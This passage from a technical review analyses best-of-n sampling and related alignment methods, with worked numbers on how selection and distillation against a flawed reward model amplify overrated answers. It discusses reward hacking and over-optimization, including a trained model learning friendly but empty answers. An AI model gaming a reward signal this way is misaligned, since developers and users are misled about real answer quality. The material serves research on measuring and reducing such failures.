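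Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that prevents extra samples from increasing reward hacking. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. As N grows, this approaches the threshold filter described earlier, with an estimated threshold for each prompt. With M = 64 and a perfect reward model, its win rate approaches 99.2%, the same as best-of-128. But in the example with 1% of answers overrated, those answers would make up 64% of the top 1/64, so the variant would return one 64% of the time however large N became. The developer therefore still has to choose M well. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs performance that never falls as N grows.

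### Softer and combined selection rules

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). With β = 1, it would choose among the four ice answers with probabilities of 58%, 26%, 12% and 4%. As n grows, its output approaches the exponential tilt. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the tilt to this output is at most

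sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

With 128 samples, the bound is 0.002 nats for β = 1 and 0.29 nats for β = 0.2. For β = 0.1, a bound of 0.1 nats would require about 55,000 samples. The bound is not useful when β is very small, where the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

A method that closely approximates the exponential tilt isn't necessarily robust to reward model errors. If the reward model gave the worst ice answer a score of 5, soft best-of-n with β = 1 would return that answer 93% of the time. Huang and colleagues note that the tilt can fail to reach the lowest possible regret, whatever the value of β.

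Regularized best-of-n, from Jinnai and colleagues, adjusts each answer's score before choosing the highest. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, the main version favours answers that keep the result close to the reference model's distribution, so an unusual answer needs a higher reward to win. A simpler version adds a multiple of the answer's log-probability under the reference model, which can also penalize good long answers. In the RRHF example, the three ice answers had rewards of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.3 and log-probabilities of −27.2, −10.8 and −8.4. Adding a tenth of the log-probability gives −0.82, 0.02 and −0.54, so the second answer wins and the first, which has the fullest explanation, comes last.

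*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from May 2026, generalizes this to several models. Its method scores each sampled answer with a weighted sum of reward-model scores and log-probabilities from language models, then selects one the way soft best-of-n does. The developer fits the weights on a small set of prompts where the true reward is known, and a model that is usually wrong can get a negative weight.

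Combining models helps most when their errors are unrelated. In the paper's simplified model of yes-or-no questions, if one scorer is right 84% of the time, four scorers with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four are right only 90% of the time, and no number of them can exceed 92%. Reward models trained on the same preference data may well share many of their errors, so adding more of them could help less than it would if their errors were independent.

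### Choosing n from rated answers

A developer can also keep ordinary best-of-n and look for the n at which true quality peaks, but can't find it from the reward model's scores alone. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n on GSM8K with three small reference models, using an OASST reward model to choose among the answers. As n increased, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

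Their October 2026 method needs only a log with one rated answer per prompt and some unrated samples from the same model. It uses the samples to estimate each rated answer's reward quantile Q. Best-of-n is n · Qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to return that answer, so weighting the ratings by this factor estimates the true quality of best-of-n without running it. For n = 128, a rated answer at the 99% quantile gets a weight of 36, and one at the median gets a weight near zero. The full method also predicts the ratings of the unrated samples and uses the logged ratings to correct errors in those predictions.

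The estimate loses precision as n grows, because fewer of the rated answers get much weight. By a standard formula for weighted averages, 1,000 rated answers give about as much precision as 438 direct tests of best-of-4, but only as much as 16 direct tests of best-of-128. In a synthetic test, the 95% confidence interval was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

Choosing the n with the highest estimate can therefore select a lucky overestimate, the same problem best-of-n has with answers. A more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer at each n, then chooses the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data, the developer can set in advance the probability that the chosen n does at least as well as a single answer. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST reward model, always using n = 256 often reduced accuracy,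 and the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

Khalaf and colleagues had already proposed tuning n with true rewards, but their method needs a true reward for every sampled answer. Both approaches use one n for all prompts, even though the reward model may be reliable on some and not on others.

### Whether trained models inherit the errors

A model that perfectly imitated best-of-128 would also make the same mistakes. In the example with 1% of answers overrated, it would return an overrated answer 72% of the time, and three further exact rounds of best-of-2 distillation would raise that to almost 100%.

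Training is inexact, and a model that falls short of its target may pick up fewer of the reward model's errors. But training can also make a flawed answer more than n times as likely, which best-of-n can never do. The model can even learn a flaw as a general habit. The online version of RRHF, for example, learned to give friendly but empty answers.

Over-optimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as a proxy for true quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

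Fresh preference data should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k stages, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every stage, and they did not test the calculation. J-BOND moves its anchor but keeps the same reward model, so it isn't equivalent.

Sessa and colleagues conjectured that BOND's log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than a raw score. This is true for errors in the size of a score. Suppose normal answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of answers are flawed. If the flawed answers score 3, they make up 11% of the exponential tilt with β = 1. If they score 10, they make up 99%. With best-of-4, they make up about 4% in both cases, because only the ranking matters.

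Converting a reward model's scores to ranks can't correct mistakes in their order. A flawed answer that scores highest gets the highest possible log-quantile reward, and best-of-n selects it more often as n grows. Sriraman and Block's bound on reward error also depends only on order, and it grows with n for the same reason.

The measurements with gold reward models don't show a general advantage for ranks either. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak gain grew with preference data according to the same formula for best-of-n, which uses ranks, and for the tilt, which uses scores. PPO, which also optimizes raw scores, reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. None of these experiments tested a model trained to imitate best-of-n. A direct test would train BOND models at several values of n and score them with a separate gold model. Neither the BOND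 experiments nor those on variational best-of-n did this.
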